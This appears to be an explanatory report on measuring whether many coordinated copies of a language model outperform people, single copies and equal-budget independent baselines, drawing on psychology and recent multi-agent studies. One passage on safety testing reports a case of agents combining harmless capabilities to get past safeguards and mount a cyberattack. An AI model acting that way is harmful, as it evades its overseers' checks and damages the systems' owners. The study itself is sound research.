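# Measuring whether many coordinated AI copies form a collectively superhuman system

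## What it means for many copies to be superhuman together

A collectively superhuman AI system is a group of AI agents that together far outperform people, whether or not any one of them would do so alone. The idea matters most for copies of a single model. Once a developer has trained a model, they can run ten thousand copies of it, which can divide up a problem, share findings and return one answer. Testing whether such a group is superhuman *as a group* is difficult because the result depends heavily on what the tester compares it with.

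### Agents, copies and collectives

An agent is one running instance of an AI model that can take steps, use tools such as a search engine, and exchange messages. These models are mostly large language models, which learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and copies are agents that run the same model with the same weights. Copies can write different things because the software usually picks each next piece of text with some randomness, and a developer can give each copy different instructions or documents. A collective is a set of agents that exchange information and return a joint result. Its organisation is the rule that determines who writes what, who reads it and how the group settles on an answer.

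Commercial products often have one agent coordinate others. In Anthropic's Claude Research, a lead agent breaks up a question and hands the parts to subagents, some of which search while another handles citations. According to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), Anthropic wrote these roles into the prompts by hand, including how many agents to start. Claude Code, which writes software, delegates in a similar way, but there two copies may also edit the same code and interfere with each other.

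Researchers also study looser arrangements. In the debates in *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026), agents exchange answers and reasons in free text for two or three rounds. With a blackboard, agents post messages on a common board and read what the others have posted. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) proposes a still looser "scientific ecosystem", in which one group of agents publishes a finished result and a separate group tries to replicate it without knowing how the first group worked. The groups range in size from a handful of agents to the roughly 10,000 that solved a famous problem about fluid flow, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

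All of this takes computing power, which researchers commonly measure in tokens, the short chunks of text that a language model reads and writes. A token budget is the amount of text that a model or a collective may generate on a task. Suppose five copies work separately on a sum whose right answer is 12, each writes 2,000 tokens, and they answer 15, 15, 12, 15 and 9. The majority vote, the answer that agents working separately give most often, is 15, which is wrong. But one copy answered 12, so the question counts as a success under pass@n for n = 5, even if nobody looking at the five answers could tell which one to trust. Pass@n is the probability that at least one of n independent attempts is correct. The five copies wrote 10,000 tokens in total, so a fair comparison for a collective that uses 10,000 tokens to discuss the sum is with all five copies rather than with one.

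The independent baseline is the same agents working separately with the same token budget. Psychologists who study human groups call this a nominal group. The interaction gain is how much better the collective performs than this baseline.

### Bostrom's definition and what it demands

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms of greater-than-human intelligence: collective, speed and quality. The EA Forum wiki defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose performance "across many very general domains vastly outstrips" that of any existing cognitive system. Its entry *Speed superintelligence* describes a system with the abilities of an ordinary human mind that works far more quickly. *Quality superintelligence* describes one that is at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent.

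*Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book *Superintelligence*, compares the benefits of speed and numbers. Someone who worked at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would find it only a bit sooner than one. Numbers help most when the work splits into parts that people can do at the same time. The notes conclude that anything a collective can do, a comparably fast single mind could do at least as well. They consider only one counterexample, that groups often bring together people with different knowledge and approaches, and even that exception looks weaker for copies of one model. There is a practical reason to doubt the conclusion for present-day AI, though. Epoch AI pointed out in August 2025 that pushing the same number of tokens through a single agent would require an ability to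 handle very long texts that language models lacked. Splitting the work among copies avoids this limit.

Bostrom's definition requires a collective to "vastly" outperform any current cognitive system across "many very general domains." A narrow win doesn't qualify, nor does beating everyone at proving theorems while being mediocre at the rest. The comparison with any current cognitive system is the hardest part to satisfy, because companies and research fields are cognitive systems too. A group of copies that outperforms the cleverest person alive may still fall short of a large laboratory. Bostrom also ties the threshold to the early twenty-first century, and grants that humanity today could count as approaching superintelligence by Pleistocene standards. One reader in the discussion under *Superintelligence 5* objected that a threshold that changes with the date, and is higher for groups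 than for individuals, can hardly play an interesting part in an argument.

The objection is strong against "superintelligence" as a single landmark, but much weaker against a test that specifies which person, team or institution the system must beat, and what time, tools and money those people have. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), defines such a standard. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and it must do so on virtually all tasks. The limits on time and technology keep the hypothetical experts from winning by building a superintelligence first. The report allows that one such system might consist of millions of instances. Nobody can run that contest, but it shows how far a win over one expert on one benchmark falls short of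 the full claim.

### Three claims that people run together

Calling a group of copies superhuman may mean that the group outperforms the human baseline or that it outperforms one copy working alone. It may also mean that the group's advantage comes from interaction, so the same copies working separately on the same token budget would have done worse. Each of these can be true while the other two are false.

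| Case | Beats the human yardstick | Beats one copy | Interaction gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand copies of an already superhuman model never exchange a message, and the user takes any one answer | Yes | No | No |
| Copies of a weak model work apart; their majority vote beats one copy but loses to a competent person | No | Yes | No |
| Copies of a weak model talk, and beat a majority vote of equal cost, but do worse than one copy | No | No | Yes |
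| Copies of a model below expert level pool their findings and beat an expert team, one copy and the independent baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A thousand copies that don't communicate with each other are superhuman only in the sense that each copy already was. If the user counted votes among them, the answer might well be better than one copy's, but the improvement wouldn't come from interaction.

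A group can show an interaction gain without any advantage over a single copy if voting lowers accuracy on the questions being tested. Suppose one copy gets 40 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and three copies err independently. A majority vote of the three will get only about 35 right, because on most questions the wrong answer is more likely to win. If the three copies instead discuss the questions, using the same total compute as the vote, and get 38 right, they beat the vote but still do worse than one copy. He and colleagues rule this out by requiring a group to beat a single agent before they compare it with the vote.

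In practice, people most often confuse beating one copy with gaining from interaction. Epoch AI reports that Claude Research outperformed a single agent running Claude Opus 4 by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. The multi-agent version also used 3.75 times as many tokens, and Epoch AI attributes many of the improvements in such systems to the extra tokens. The result is good evidence that the product beats one agent, but it doesn't show whether coordination contributed anything. Testing that would require running nearly four single agents on each question, choosing among their reports, and measuring how much of the 90.2% advantage remained.

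Formal definitions divide on the same point. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, define collective intelligence by the inequality

g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) > max fᵢ(x),

where fᵢ(x) is what agent i produces alone on the input x, g is what the group produces, and I is the structure of their interaction. In words, the group must surpass its best individual acting alone. Among copies there is no standing best individual, since they differ only by chance and by what each has in front of it, so over a whole test this comes close to asking the collective to beat one copy. (Applied question by question, the maximum becomes the far stricter pass@n standard.) The inequality contains no token budget, and so a big enough group could satisfy it by spending more. He and colleagues hold the budget fixed and call a group collectively intelligent only when it outperforms independent agents that cost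 the same. For finding out whether interaction does any work, theirs is the definition to use. Li and colleagues do make the underlying point themselves: n agents that never read each other's output are equivalent to n independent agents, however capable each one is.

### Why the scores of single models do not settle it

Nearly all published scores describe one model working alone. Singer and Garzino Demo review the best-known benchmarks, including a test of 57 school and professional subjects and several public leaderboards, and find that all of them rank single models. We can't infer from such a score how well a group of copies would perform, because the group could do better or worse than one copy. Copies that divide up a collection of documents too large for any one of them to read can reach an answer that none would have found alone. But copies that exchange messages can also make each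 other worse. He and colleagues note that discussion tends to pull agents towards the majority even when a minority has the right answer, and that one agent's failure can spread to the rest through what it writes. As of June 2026, Genewein and colleagues listed how much synergy, if any, a group of identical language models can achieve as an open research question.

This matters for safety testing because a laboratory may test one copy of a model, find that it cannot carry out some dangerous task, and release it on that basis, after which customers run thousands of copies. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that most methods for making AI safe assume a single powerful system, and that general abilities may first appear in a network of agents without anyone recognising it immediately. It gives the example of a financial report that no single agent in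 the network could have produced. A coordinating agent has one agent find market news and company filings, another extract the figures, and a third run code for the trend analysis, then writes up the result. The paper is concerned that dangerous abilities could arise in the same way, and *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) describes a case in which agents combine individually harmless capabilities to get past safeguards and carry out a cyberattack.

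The argument only partly applies to copies. Tomašev and colleagues are writing about agents with complementary skills, whereas copies have the same skills and differ in the tools, instructions and information they receive. If a tester gave one copy all the tools in the financial example, much of the apparently collective ability might disappear. Any that remained would come from dividing the work and comparing findings, and a test of one copy would miss it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that routinely solve tasks none of their members can solve alone, across enough domains to count as general. This is a sensible signal, but as stated it does not hold the token budget fixed, so a network could meet it just by using more tokens.

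For someone worried about harm, it may not matter whether the copies communicate. If a thousand copies each try to break into a computer system and one succeeds, the system's owner has no reason to care whether they talked. The source of the advantage matters when choosing how to counter it. Limits on computing power would restrain a group whose advantage comes from making many attempts. If the group depends on pooling what its members know, restricting which copies can message each other could also restrain it.

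### What copies share with human groups

Psychologists and organisation researchers met most of these problems long before there were AI agents. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, point out that the social sciences have spent a century studying how team size, hierarchy, division of roles and network structure affect what groups achieve, and that almost none of this work has reached research on AI reasoning. One exception is the independent baseline, which compares a group with the same individuals working apart and, in its strictest form, credits those individuals whenever any one of them is right. This baseline comes from experiments on people, which also provide much experience with measures that looked sound and then failed to replicate.

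Still, copies are unusual group members. A developer can duplicate an agent, including its memory of the work so far, and halt the duplicate when the job is done, whereas a company that wants another good engineer has to find one, who then starts with no knowledge of the project. Messages also travel fast enough that, as Genewein and colleagues observe, an AI chief executive might in a literal sense talk to every employee, which would remove much of the need for layers of management. Copies may also be less likely to pursue conflicting goals. Singer and Garzino Demo add that agents avoid the interpersonal friction that makes diverse human teams harder to run, and they expect the computing costs of coordinating agents to be manageable, often negligible. That expectation is too optimistic, since agents use tokens for every message they write or read, and could have used those tokens for another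 attempt at the problem.

The largest difference between copies and a human team is that the copies share weights, which puts them at a disadvantage. People on a team have usually had different teachers and made different mistakes. Singer and Garzino Demo describe three ways to make AI agents differ: more randomness in how they choose their words, prompts that set them different perspectives, and different underlying models. Copies share one model, so they can differ only in the first two ways. One copy can reason as an economist and another as a political theorist, and both may notice things that a single agent would have missed. But if the model's training data had a gap about some chemical interaction, the copy that plays the critic will generally have the same gap as the copy it is criticising.

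## Comparing a group with the same agents working apart

### Nominal groups and process loss

The independent baseline comes from research on brainstorming. In 1957 Alex Osborn, who popularised the technique, claimed that the average person thinks up twice as many ideas in a group as alone, provided that members don't criticise one another. Taylor, Berry and Block tested this a year later. They had twelve groups of four men, and forty-eight men working alone, brainstorm on the same three problems. They then randomly sorted the forty-eight into twelve "nominal groups" of four, pooled the ideas in each, and counted repeated ideas only once. A nominal group's output is what we would expect from four people if working together neither helped nor hindered them. Diehl and Stroebe report in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (1987) that the nominal groups produced nearly twice as many different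 ideas as the real ones. If Taylor and colleagues had compared each real group with one person, the groups would probably have looked productive.

Diehl and Stroebe list 22 experiments of this kind. Nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them. The other four found no difference, and all of them used groups of two. Studies that averaged the quality of the ideas or counted only the good ones got inconsistent results.

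To find out why groups lose ideas, Diehl and Stroebe put people in separate rooms with lights that showed which of the four was speaking. In one condition, participants couldn't hear each other but could speak only when nobody else was speaking. These foursomes produced about 46 ideas, compared with 103 when participants could ignore the lights and 56 in ordinary face-to-face groups. There were only three foursomes in each condition, but the gap is too large to be chance. Most of the loss therefore came from waiting for a turn, which psychologists call production blocking. In a later review, Stroebe and Diehl found that even the best remedies had only raised group members to the level they would have reached alone. AI agents can avoid production blocking because they can all write at once, but comparing a group with the same members working apart is just as useful for them.

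The psychologist Ivan Steiner put the general idea in an equation, which *The case of process loss in a variety of tasks* gives as

actual productivity = potential productivity − process loss.

Potential productivity is the most that the members could achieve together, given their abilities and the task. The University of Oregon course notes *Task performance* explain how it varies with the type of task. When members' work is added together, the group should exceed its best member. When the group averages its members' estimates, it should do better than most of them, because their errors partly cancel. On a disjunctive task, where one member's right answer is enough, the group should match its best member. Most questions that researchers give AI groups are disjunctive.

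### Beating the average member and beating the best

On problems with a right answer, human groups usually do better than their average member and worse than their best one, according to the University of Oregon's *Group Problem Solving*. A group tends to adopt the right answer only once two members have found it. For insight puzzles, one member is enough, because people recognise the solution when they see it.

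Beating the average member is weak evidence that discussion helped. A 1930s study by Shaw found that groups solved problems better than individuals, and social scientists often cited it as proof that interaction helps. *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems* (Lorge and Solomon, 1955) showed that ability alone could account for Shaw's data. If each person solves a puzzle with probability p, then a group of n people contains at least one solver with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which AI researchers call pass@n. When one person in three can solve the puzzle, a group of four will include a solver 80% of the time, even if the other three contribute nothing.

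Many groups fail to match the best of the same number of people working alone. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, groups of four had to work out a hidden rule. They found correct hypotheses only about as well as the second-best of four people working alone, although they matched the best of the four at rejecting implausible hypotheses.

But groups can also beat their best members. In Patrick Laughlin's study, *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), participants worked out which of ten numbers each of ten letters stood for. On each trial they proposed an equation in letters, received the answer in letters, and then learned whether a hypothesis about the code was correct. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of individuals. Scientific American reported that pairs did no better than two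 people working separately. Wiley and Jensen also found, in *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* (2006), that groups of three beat the best individuals on this type of puzzle.

### The equal-budget ladder

He and colleagues adapt these comparisons to AI agents and add the cost. They first run the model as independent agents, giving each one the information that a member of the group would have, and record the average number of tokens that an agent generates, c₁. Then they run the group. If the group generates k tokens in total, its budget is equivalent to

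n_B = k / c₁

independent agents. Four agents that debate at length can easily use the budget of eight or nine.

The group then has to pass three tests in order. It reaches level 1 if it beats a single agent, level 2 if it beats the majority vote of n_B independent agents, and level 3 if it beats their pass@n. He and colleagues count a level as reached only when a statistical test paired by question confirms the win.

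Suppose that an independent agent answers question x correctly with probability pₓ. All n agents fail with probability (1 − pₓ)ⁿ, so

pass@n = 1 − Eₓ[(1 − pₓ)ⁿ],

where Eₓ means the average over all questions. No rule that picks one of the n answers can do better than this. If every answer is wrong, then whichever one the rule picks is wrong too. The rule can therefore be right only when at least one agent is right, which happens pass@n of the time. This holds whether the rule counts votes, favours the most confident agent, or relies on a brilliant judge who reads everything the agents wrote. A group that reliably scores above pass@n must have reached right answers that the separate agents didn't produce.

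Suppose five independent agents answer yes-or-no questions, and each has a 60% chance of getting any given question right. A majority vote is right when at least three of them are right. Now suppose a group with the same budget scores 80%.

| Reference | Accuracy | Result for a group scoring 80% |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 60.0% | Ahead by 20.0 points (level 1) |
| Majority vote of five | 68.3% | Ahead by 11.7 points (level 2) |
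| Pass@5 | 99.0% | Behind by 19.0 points |

The group's discussion worked better than counting votes, but it may only have helped the agents choose among answers they would have found separately. At least one of the five independent agents nearly always has the right answer, so a good judge choosing among their answers might also have reached 80%.

We can't calculate these references from the average alone. If the agents were always right on 60 of 100 questions and always wrong on the other 40, the vote and pass@5 would both be 60%, and the same group would have beaten all three references. Since copies tend to fail on the same questions, a tester has to estimate the references from real answers. For one of their benchmarks, He and colleagues ran 32 independent agents on each question and calculated how often a random draw of n answers would include a right one.

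Laughlin's puzzles suggest how a group could beat pass@n even when every agent sees the same problem. Suppose a problem takes five steps, and an agent gets each step right 60% of the time. One agent finishes correctly about 8% of the time, and pass@5 is about 33%. If five agents instead compare their work after each step and can tell which version is right, they fail a step only when all five get it wrong, so they would finish correctly about 95% of the time. This works only if the agents can recognise a correct step and their messages don't use up the budget.

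### Results when every agent sees the whole task

On standard benchmarks, AI groups have so far shown little sign of outperforming the same agents working apart. He and colleagues tested three existing methods with copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run). The methods were debate, DeLM, in which agents share a board, and AOrchestra, in which a coordinator delegates subtasks. The six benchmarks covered graduate-level science questions, long documents, PDFs with page images, research in a large document collection, software repair and formal proofs. No method beat the majority vote on any benchmark by more than chance could explain. He and colleagues say the methods stayed at or below the vote, which is slightly too strong, because some estimates on the science questions were about two points above it.

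Some of the losses were large. Eight agents in a debate scored about 17 points below the vote on software repair and 18 points below it on the document research. The shared board scored 51 points below the vote on software repair, but I would not attribute that whole gap to interaction.

In DeLM and AOrchestra, an agent that hadn't recorded an answer when its run stopped contributed nothing to the vote, whereas debating agents had to give a final answer.

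Groups built on a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, did no better. He and colleagues tested groups of four agents on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. A shared board scored 90.9% on a budget equal to 4.22 independent agents, and a two-round debate scored 89.9% on a budget equal to 4.24. Pass@n at those budgets was about 94.8%. Neither group beat a single agent by a confirmed margin, so both stayed at level 0. However, a single agent already answers about nine in ten of these questions correctly, which leaves few errors for discussion to correct.

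Only better selection beat the vote. He and colleagues added a reviewer that read the 9B agents' answers on a shared board and picked one. A 27B reviewer beat the vote by 4 to 13 points on all four benchmarks where they tried it. A 9B reviewer, which is the fairer test for copies of one model, had a confirmed advantage only on the document research.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) avoided the ceiling problem by using 23 small open-weight models that still make many mistakes. Three copies of a model debated for three rounds, and the control was a majority vote over nine independent answers from the same model. The table gives the average accuracy across the models.

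| Task | One agent | Debate | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School maths word problems | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic multiple choice | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common-sense questions | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Average | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% |

The third column suggests that debate's advantage in the first two columns comes from having nine answers instead of one. This is a simpler explanation than those reviewed by Tillmann (2025) in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, which reports that multi-agent systems often outperform single ones and that researchers mainly credit the agents' different perspectives and their feedback to each other. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) similarly found that, with other open-weight models, debate was slightly ahead of voting on average,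 with many wins and losses cancelling out.

Ferreira and colleagues also found that the debate transcripts had grown too long for some models to read in full, and that the software had given no warning. Debate appeared to be 1.8 points worse than voting before they corrected this error, and level with it afterwards. An equal-budget test can therefore be unfair to the group as well as to the baseline.

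*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares two theories of why debate so often ties with the vote. In the first, by Choi and colleagues, each agent keeps a tally of support for each possible answer and adds the answers it reads to that tally. Copies draw their answers from the same distribution, so the answers an agent reads are right, on average, as often as its own. Its expected chance of being right therefore stays the same from round to round, a process mathematicians call a martingale. Debate can still make the agents agree more without making them more accurate.

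In the second theory, by Hu and colleagues, agents treat each other's responses as evidence about a hidden concept behind the question, and under certain conditions the debate ends up more accurate than the first vote. The theories differ mainly in their assumptions. Choi and colleagues assume that right and wrong answers are equally persuasive. This assumption fails when a sound argument is easier to recognise than to produce, as when people solve insight puzzles. In Ferreira and colleagues' transcripts, agents corrected errors more often than they abandoned right answers, which suggests that the assumption isn't quite true of language models either. But the improvement was no larger than extra independent answers would have given, and nearly all of it came from the first exchange.

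### When a checker can pick the winner

Pass@n normally can't be achieved in practice, because nobody knows which of the n answers is right, but it can be when a machine can check them. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step is valid. FATE-M, one of He and colleagues' benchmarks, consists of algebra theorems to prove in Lean, and a set of agents solves a problem if Lean accepts any agent's proof. The second and third levels of the ladder then become practically the same, since selecting the right answer takes almost no effort.

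A system can therefore be superhuman without any interaction gain. Suppose that no mathematician can prove a certain theorem, and that one copy of a model has a 0.5% chance of proving it. If a thousand copies work independently, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one succeeds, and the checker will find the successful proof. The copies have then outperformed both people and a single copy without exchanging a message. A tester who required an interaction gain would wrongly conclude that this system is not superhuman.

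For such a system, the ladder correctly shows that interaction contributed nothing. But the comparison is fair only if both sides use the same checker. If the group can check its proofs in Lean and the independent agents have to rely on a vote, the difference may measure only the value of Lean.

Interaction could still help with checkable problems. If a proof is too long for any copy to have a realistic chance of completing it alone, even thousands of separate attempts will fail, but agents that share proven intermediate results might succeed. FATE-M gives no evidence of this, since debating agents scored about five points below the independent baseline, a difference that was not statistically reliable.

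### What equal cost leaves out

An equal-cost test doesn't measure what a government or company with an enormous budget could achieve, which depends on how well the best available organisation of agents performs when its owner doesn't care about efficiency. A group that uses half its tokens on messages fails the test if independent agents would have done better with those tokens, but it may still solve important problems.

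The result can also depend on the size of the budget. Suppose the copies' most common answer is correct on 70% of questions. As the number of copies grows, the accuracy of their majority vote levels off near 70%, because extra votes only make the most common answer more likely to win. A group that scores 65% at a small budget might lose to the vote there but beat it at a larger budget if the group's score keeps rising. An equal-budget comparison at only one budget size would not reveal this. Pass@n also rises by less with each extra agent, but it approaches 100% on questions that a copy has any chance of answering correctly.

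Efficiency can also make a group look smarter than it is. He and colleagues split any change in the margin over pass@n into a part that comes from accuracy and a part that comes from the amount of compute used. In the example of agents that are right 60% of the time, a group that scores 80% with the compute of five agents is 19 points below pass@n. If its members learn to write shorter messages and need the compute of only two agents, pass@n falls to 84% and the gap shrinks to 4 points. The group still answers 80% of questions correctly, and that figure matters more than the gap to someone worried about what the group can do.

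The meaning of "equal cost" is debatable. He and colleagues count the tokens that agents generate. Ferreira and colleagues matched generated tokens almost exactly, but their debates used 3.4 times as many total tokens as the vote, because the agents kept rereading each other's work. The debates also took 1.6 times as long. Counting only generated tokens therefore favours groups that read a lot. This strengthens the negative results above, because the groups failed to beat the vote even with that advantage. For a positive result, it would be sensible to require that the group also wins when total tokens are matched.

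### One agent with all the tokens and all the facts

The ladder compares a group with many separate attempts. A group can also be compared with one agent that gets the whole budget and thinks for longer. This can be a stronger baseline, because the agent can carry useful intermediate results forward in its own working text, much as group members pass results to each other. Its score can therefore exceed pass@n. If a group beats pass@n, separate attempts would not have matched it, but one long attempt might have.

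Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose this comparison as a general standard. They define the collaboration gain as

Γ = Φ_M / Φ_S,

where Φ_M is the group's performance and Φ_S is the best that a single agent can achieve with the same resources. A value above 1 indicates a gain. The baseline is a good choice, but the ratio can mislead. Going from 10% to 15% gives a Γ of 1.5, while going from 90% to 95%, which halves the number of errors, gives only 1.06. It is safer to report both scores.

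Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared one agent with five multi-agent designs, including debate, on questions that require chaining several facts together. Every system had the same limit on thinking tokens. At 100 tokens, too few for much reasoning, debate averaged 37.0% and the single agent 29.0%. At 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% and debate 38.0%. At every limit above the lowest, the single agent was either the best system or statistically indistinguishable from it.

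Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect this. Let Y be the right answer, C everything that the single agent can see, and M the messages that agents write on the basis of C. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, states that

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises. An ideal reader of C could always write the same messages itself and then continue as the group would, so its lowest possible error rate is no higher than the group's.

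The theorem is sound, but real models don't make ideal use of what they read. A very large number contains all the information needed to find its prime factors, but a message stating the factors still helps someone who can't work them out. Similarly, an agent's message can make an answer easier to reach without adding any information. Tran and Kiela acknowledge that language models use long or cluttered texts poorly, and predict that groups become competitive when a single agent can no longer make good use of all the text it is given. The inequality also doesn't cover a group whose members gather new information that the single agent never sees.

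In their experiments, Google's Gemini models often stopped thinking well short of the limit when they ran as a single agent, while several calls to the same model produced more visible thinking under the same nominal limit. Equal limits don't guarantee equal use, so a tester should measure how much thinking each side used.

The comparison is most informative when each member of a group starts with different facts. He and colleagues found that four agents who forwarded their private facts to each other scored 95.9% on 65 decision tasks, far above pass@n. One agent that had all the facts from the start, with an equal budget, scored 94.2%, a difference of about one task. The group almost completely made up for having its information split up, but this is weak evidence that four agents are better than one agent that has everything.

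In DocSweep, another of He and colleagues' tests, the answer is spread over more documents than any agent can open in its 12 allowed actions. Three agents that divided up the reading and a fourth that combined their findings scored 93.0%, about 76 points above pass@n. Dividing the work clearly helped under those rules, but the 12-action limit is part of the experiment's design, and a single agent with 48 actions would be a stronger baseline. The group has a real advantage when the limit comes from the task itself, either because the documents would overflow any model's memory or because a deadline leaves no time to read them one after another.

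## How many independent agents a set of copies amounts to

A thousand copies of a model provide fewer than a thousand independent opinions. They share their training and usually work from similar prompts, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and asking more copies won't expose an error they all share. Researchers measure this overlap as error correlation, the degree to which agents fail on the same tasks or give the same wrong answers.

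### Condorcet's theorem and its assumption

The mathematical case for asking many agents goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. The theorem assumes that each voter answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p, and that voters err independently. If p is above one half, the majority becomes more reliable as voters are added, and its accuracy approaches 100%. With p at 60%, for example, the majority's accuracy rises from 68% with five voters to about 98% with 101. If p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

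Independence means that one voter's mistake tells us nothing about whether the next voter will make one. Copies that never exchange a message might seem to meet this condition, since the software generates each answer separately. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, explain why they don't. On any given question x, the copies do err independently, each with the same chance pₓ of being right. But pₓ differs between questions. If one copy fails, the question is probably hard for that model, so the next copy will probably fail too. Over a whole test, the correlation between two copies' results is

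ρ = Var(pₓ) / [p̄(1 − p̄)],

where p̄ is the average accuracy and Var(pₓ) is the variance of pₓ across questions. If all the questions are equally hard for the model, ρ is 0 and Condorcet's theorem applies. If the copies always get some questions right and always get the others wrong, ρ is 1, and a thousand copies are no more informative than one.

### The effective number of agents

The effective number of agents is the number of fully independent agents that would carry as much evidence as a given set of correlated ones. It is easiest to derive for averages. Suppose n agents each estimate a quantity, every estimate has an error variance of σ², and every pair of errors has the correlation ρ. The variance of the average combines n variances of σ² with n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², all divided by n²:

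Var(average) = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The average of k independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/k. Setting the two equal and solving for k gives

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

Survey statisticians make the same correction when they interview several people from one neighbourhood, whose answers tend to be alike.

| Agents | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
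| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Ceiling (1/ρ) | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The effective number of independent agents can't exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between agents, however many are added. At a correlation of 0.3, going from ten agents to a thousand multiplies the cost by a hundred and adds the equivalent of 0.6 of an independent agent.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that, even for averages, the formula applies directly to raw errors only if all the agents have the same error variance. The formula also leaves out constant bias. If every copy overestimates every building cost by 20%, so will their average, but the correlation doesn't reflect this because it measures only how errors vary around their mean.

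### Votes and repeated attempts have different limits

The formula doesn't carry over exactly to votes. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) gives a counterexample. To illustrate it with numbers, suppose each copy has a 60% chance of being right on any yes-or-no question. The copies all give the same answer on 30% of the questions and answer independently on the other 70%. The correlation is 0.3, so the effective number can't exceed 3.3. Yet a vote of a thousand copies gets almost all of that 70% right, which brings its overall accuracy to about 88%.

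In a second case, accuracy and correlation are the same, but the difficulty of the questions varies smoothly along a beta distribution, a common model for this. A copy is then more likely to be wrong than right on about 36% of the questions, so a vote of a thousand copies gets only about 64% right. Three independent voters would get 65%, so the effective number is a good guide here, though it is far too pessimistic in the first case. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), which studies three models predicting share prices, makes the same point for small panels, where pairwise correlations don't determine how often all three voters are right together. To find out how well a vote does, a tester should count votes in the recorded answers instead of inferring the result from ρ.

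The result of a vote also depends on whether the wrong answers are the same. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) separates how often two models fail on the same question from how often they then give the same wrong answer. If three agents out of ten give the right number and the other seven each give a different wrong number, the right answer wins the vote, but it loses if all seven give the same wrong number. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 different models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

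Pass@n cannot exceed the share of tasks that a copy has any chance of solving. Suppose that half the tasks are impossible for the model and that a copy solves each of the others 20% of the time. One copy solves 10% of all tasks, ten copies solve about 45%, and no number of independent copies solves more than 50%. The effective number of agents would be misleading here. The correlation between copies is 0.11, which limits the effective number to nine, but nine agents with uncorrelated results and a 10% chance on every task would solve 61%.

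### How correlated the errors are

Yu and colleagues ran 32 copies each of three small language models on school maths problems. Each set of 32 had an effective number of independent copies between 1.7 and 2.1. If the errors had been independent, a majority vote among the Qwen2.5-7B copies would almost always have been right, but it was right 81.9% of the time. A statistical model in which problems vary in difficulty, like the one above, came within 1.5 percentage points of the vote's actual accuracy for all three language models. For a newer model that reasons at length before answering, the effective number for 32 copies was slightly higher, at 2.5.

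Different models also make many of the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. On the main dataset, they amounted to 2.2 independent voters. Their majority vote scored 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% in a simulation of independent voting. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, so unanimity among models is much weaker evidence than it looks.

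People's errors are correlated too, but apparently less so. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones on the same kind of task. The estimate is rough because it uses labels drawn at random from a pool instead of each person's own labels. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. By the formula for averages, those figures imply that any number of such models would count as at most 1.3 independent forecasters, while the limit for people would be between 3 and 10.

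Using more accurate models may not make their errors more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are substantially more correlated among more accurate models, and among models that share a developer or a base architecture. It counts agreement only on questions that both models got wrong, so accurate models don't look correlated merely because they are often both right.

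### The Ringelmann law

Conversation can change the correlation. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, propose a law for how the effective number changes with group size. They name it after Maximilien Ringelmann, who found that people pulling a rope together exert less force than the sum of their separate efforts. They assume that the correlation in a group of N agents is cN^(−β), which turns the earlier formula into

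N_eff / N = 1 / [1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β)].

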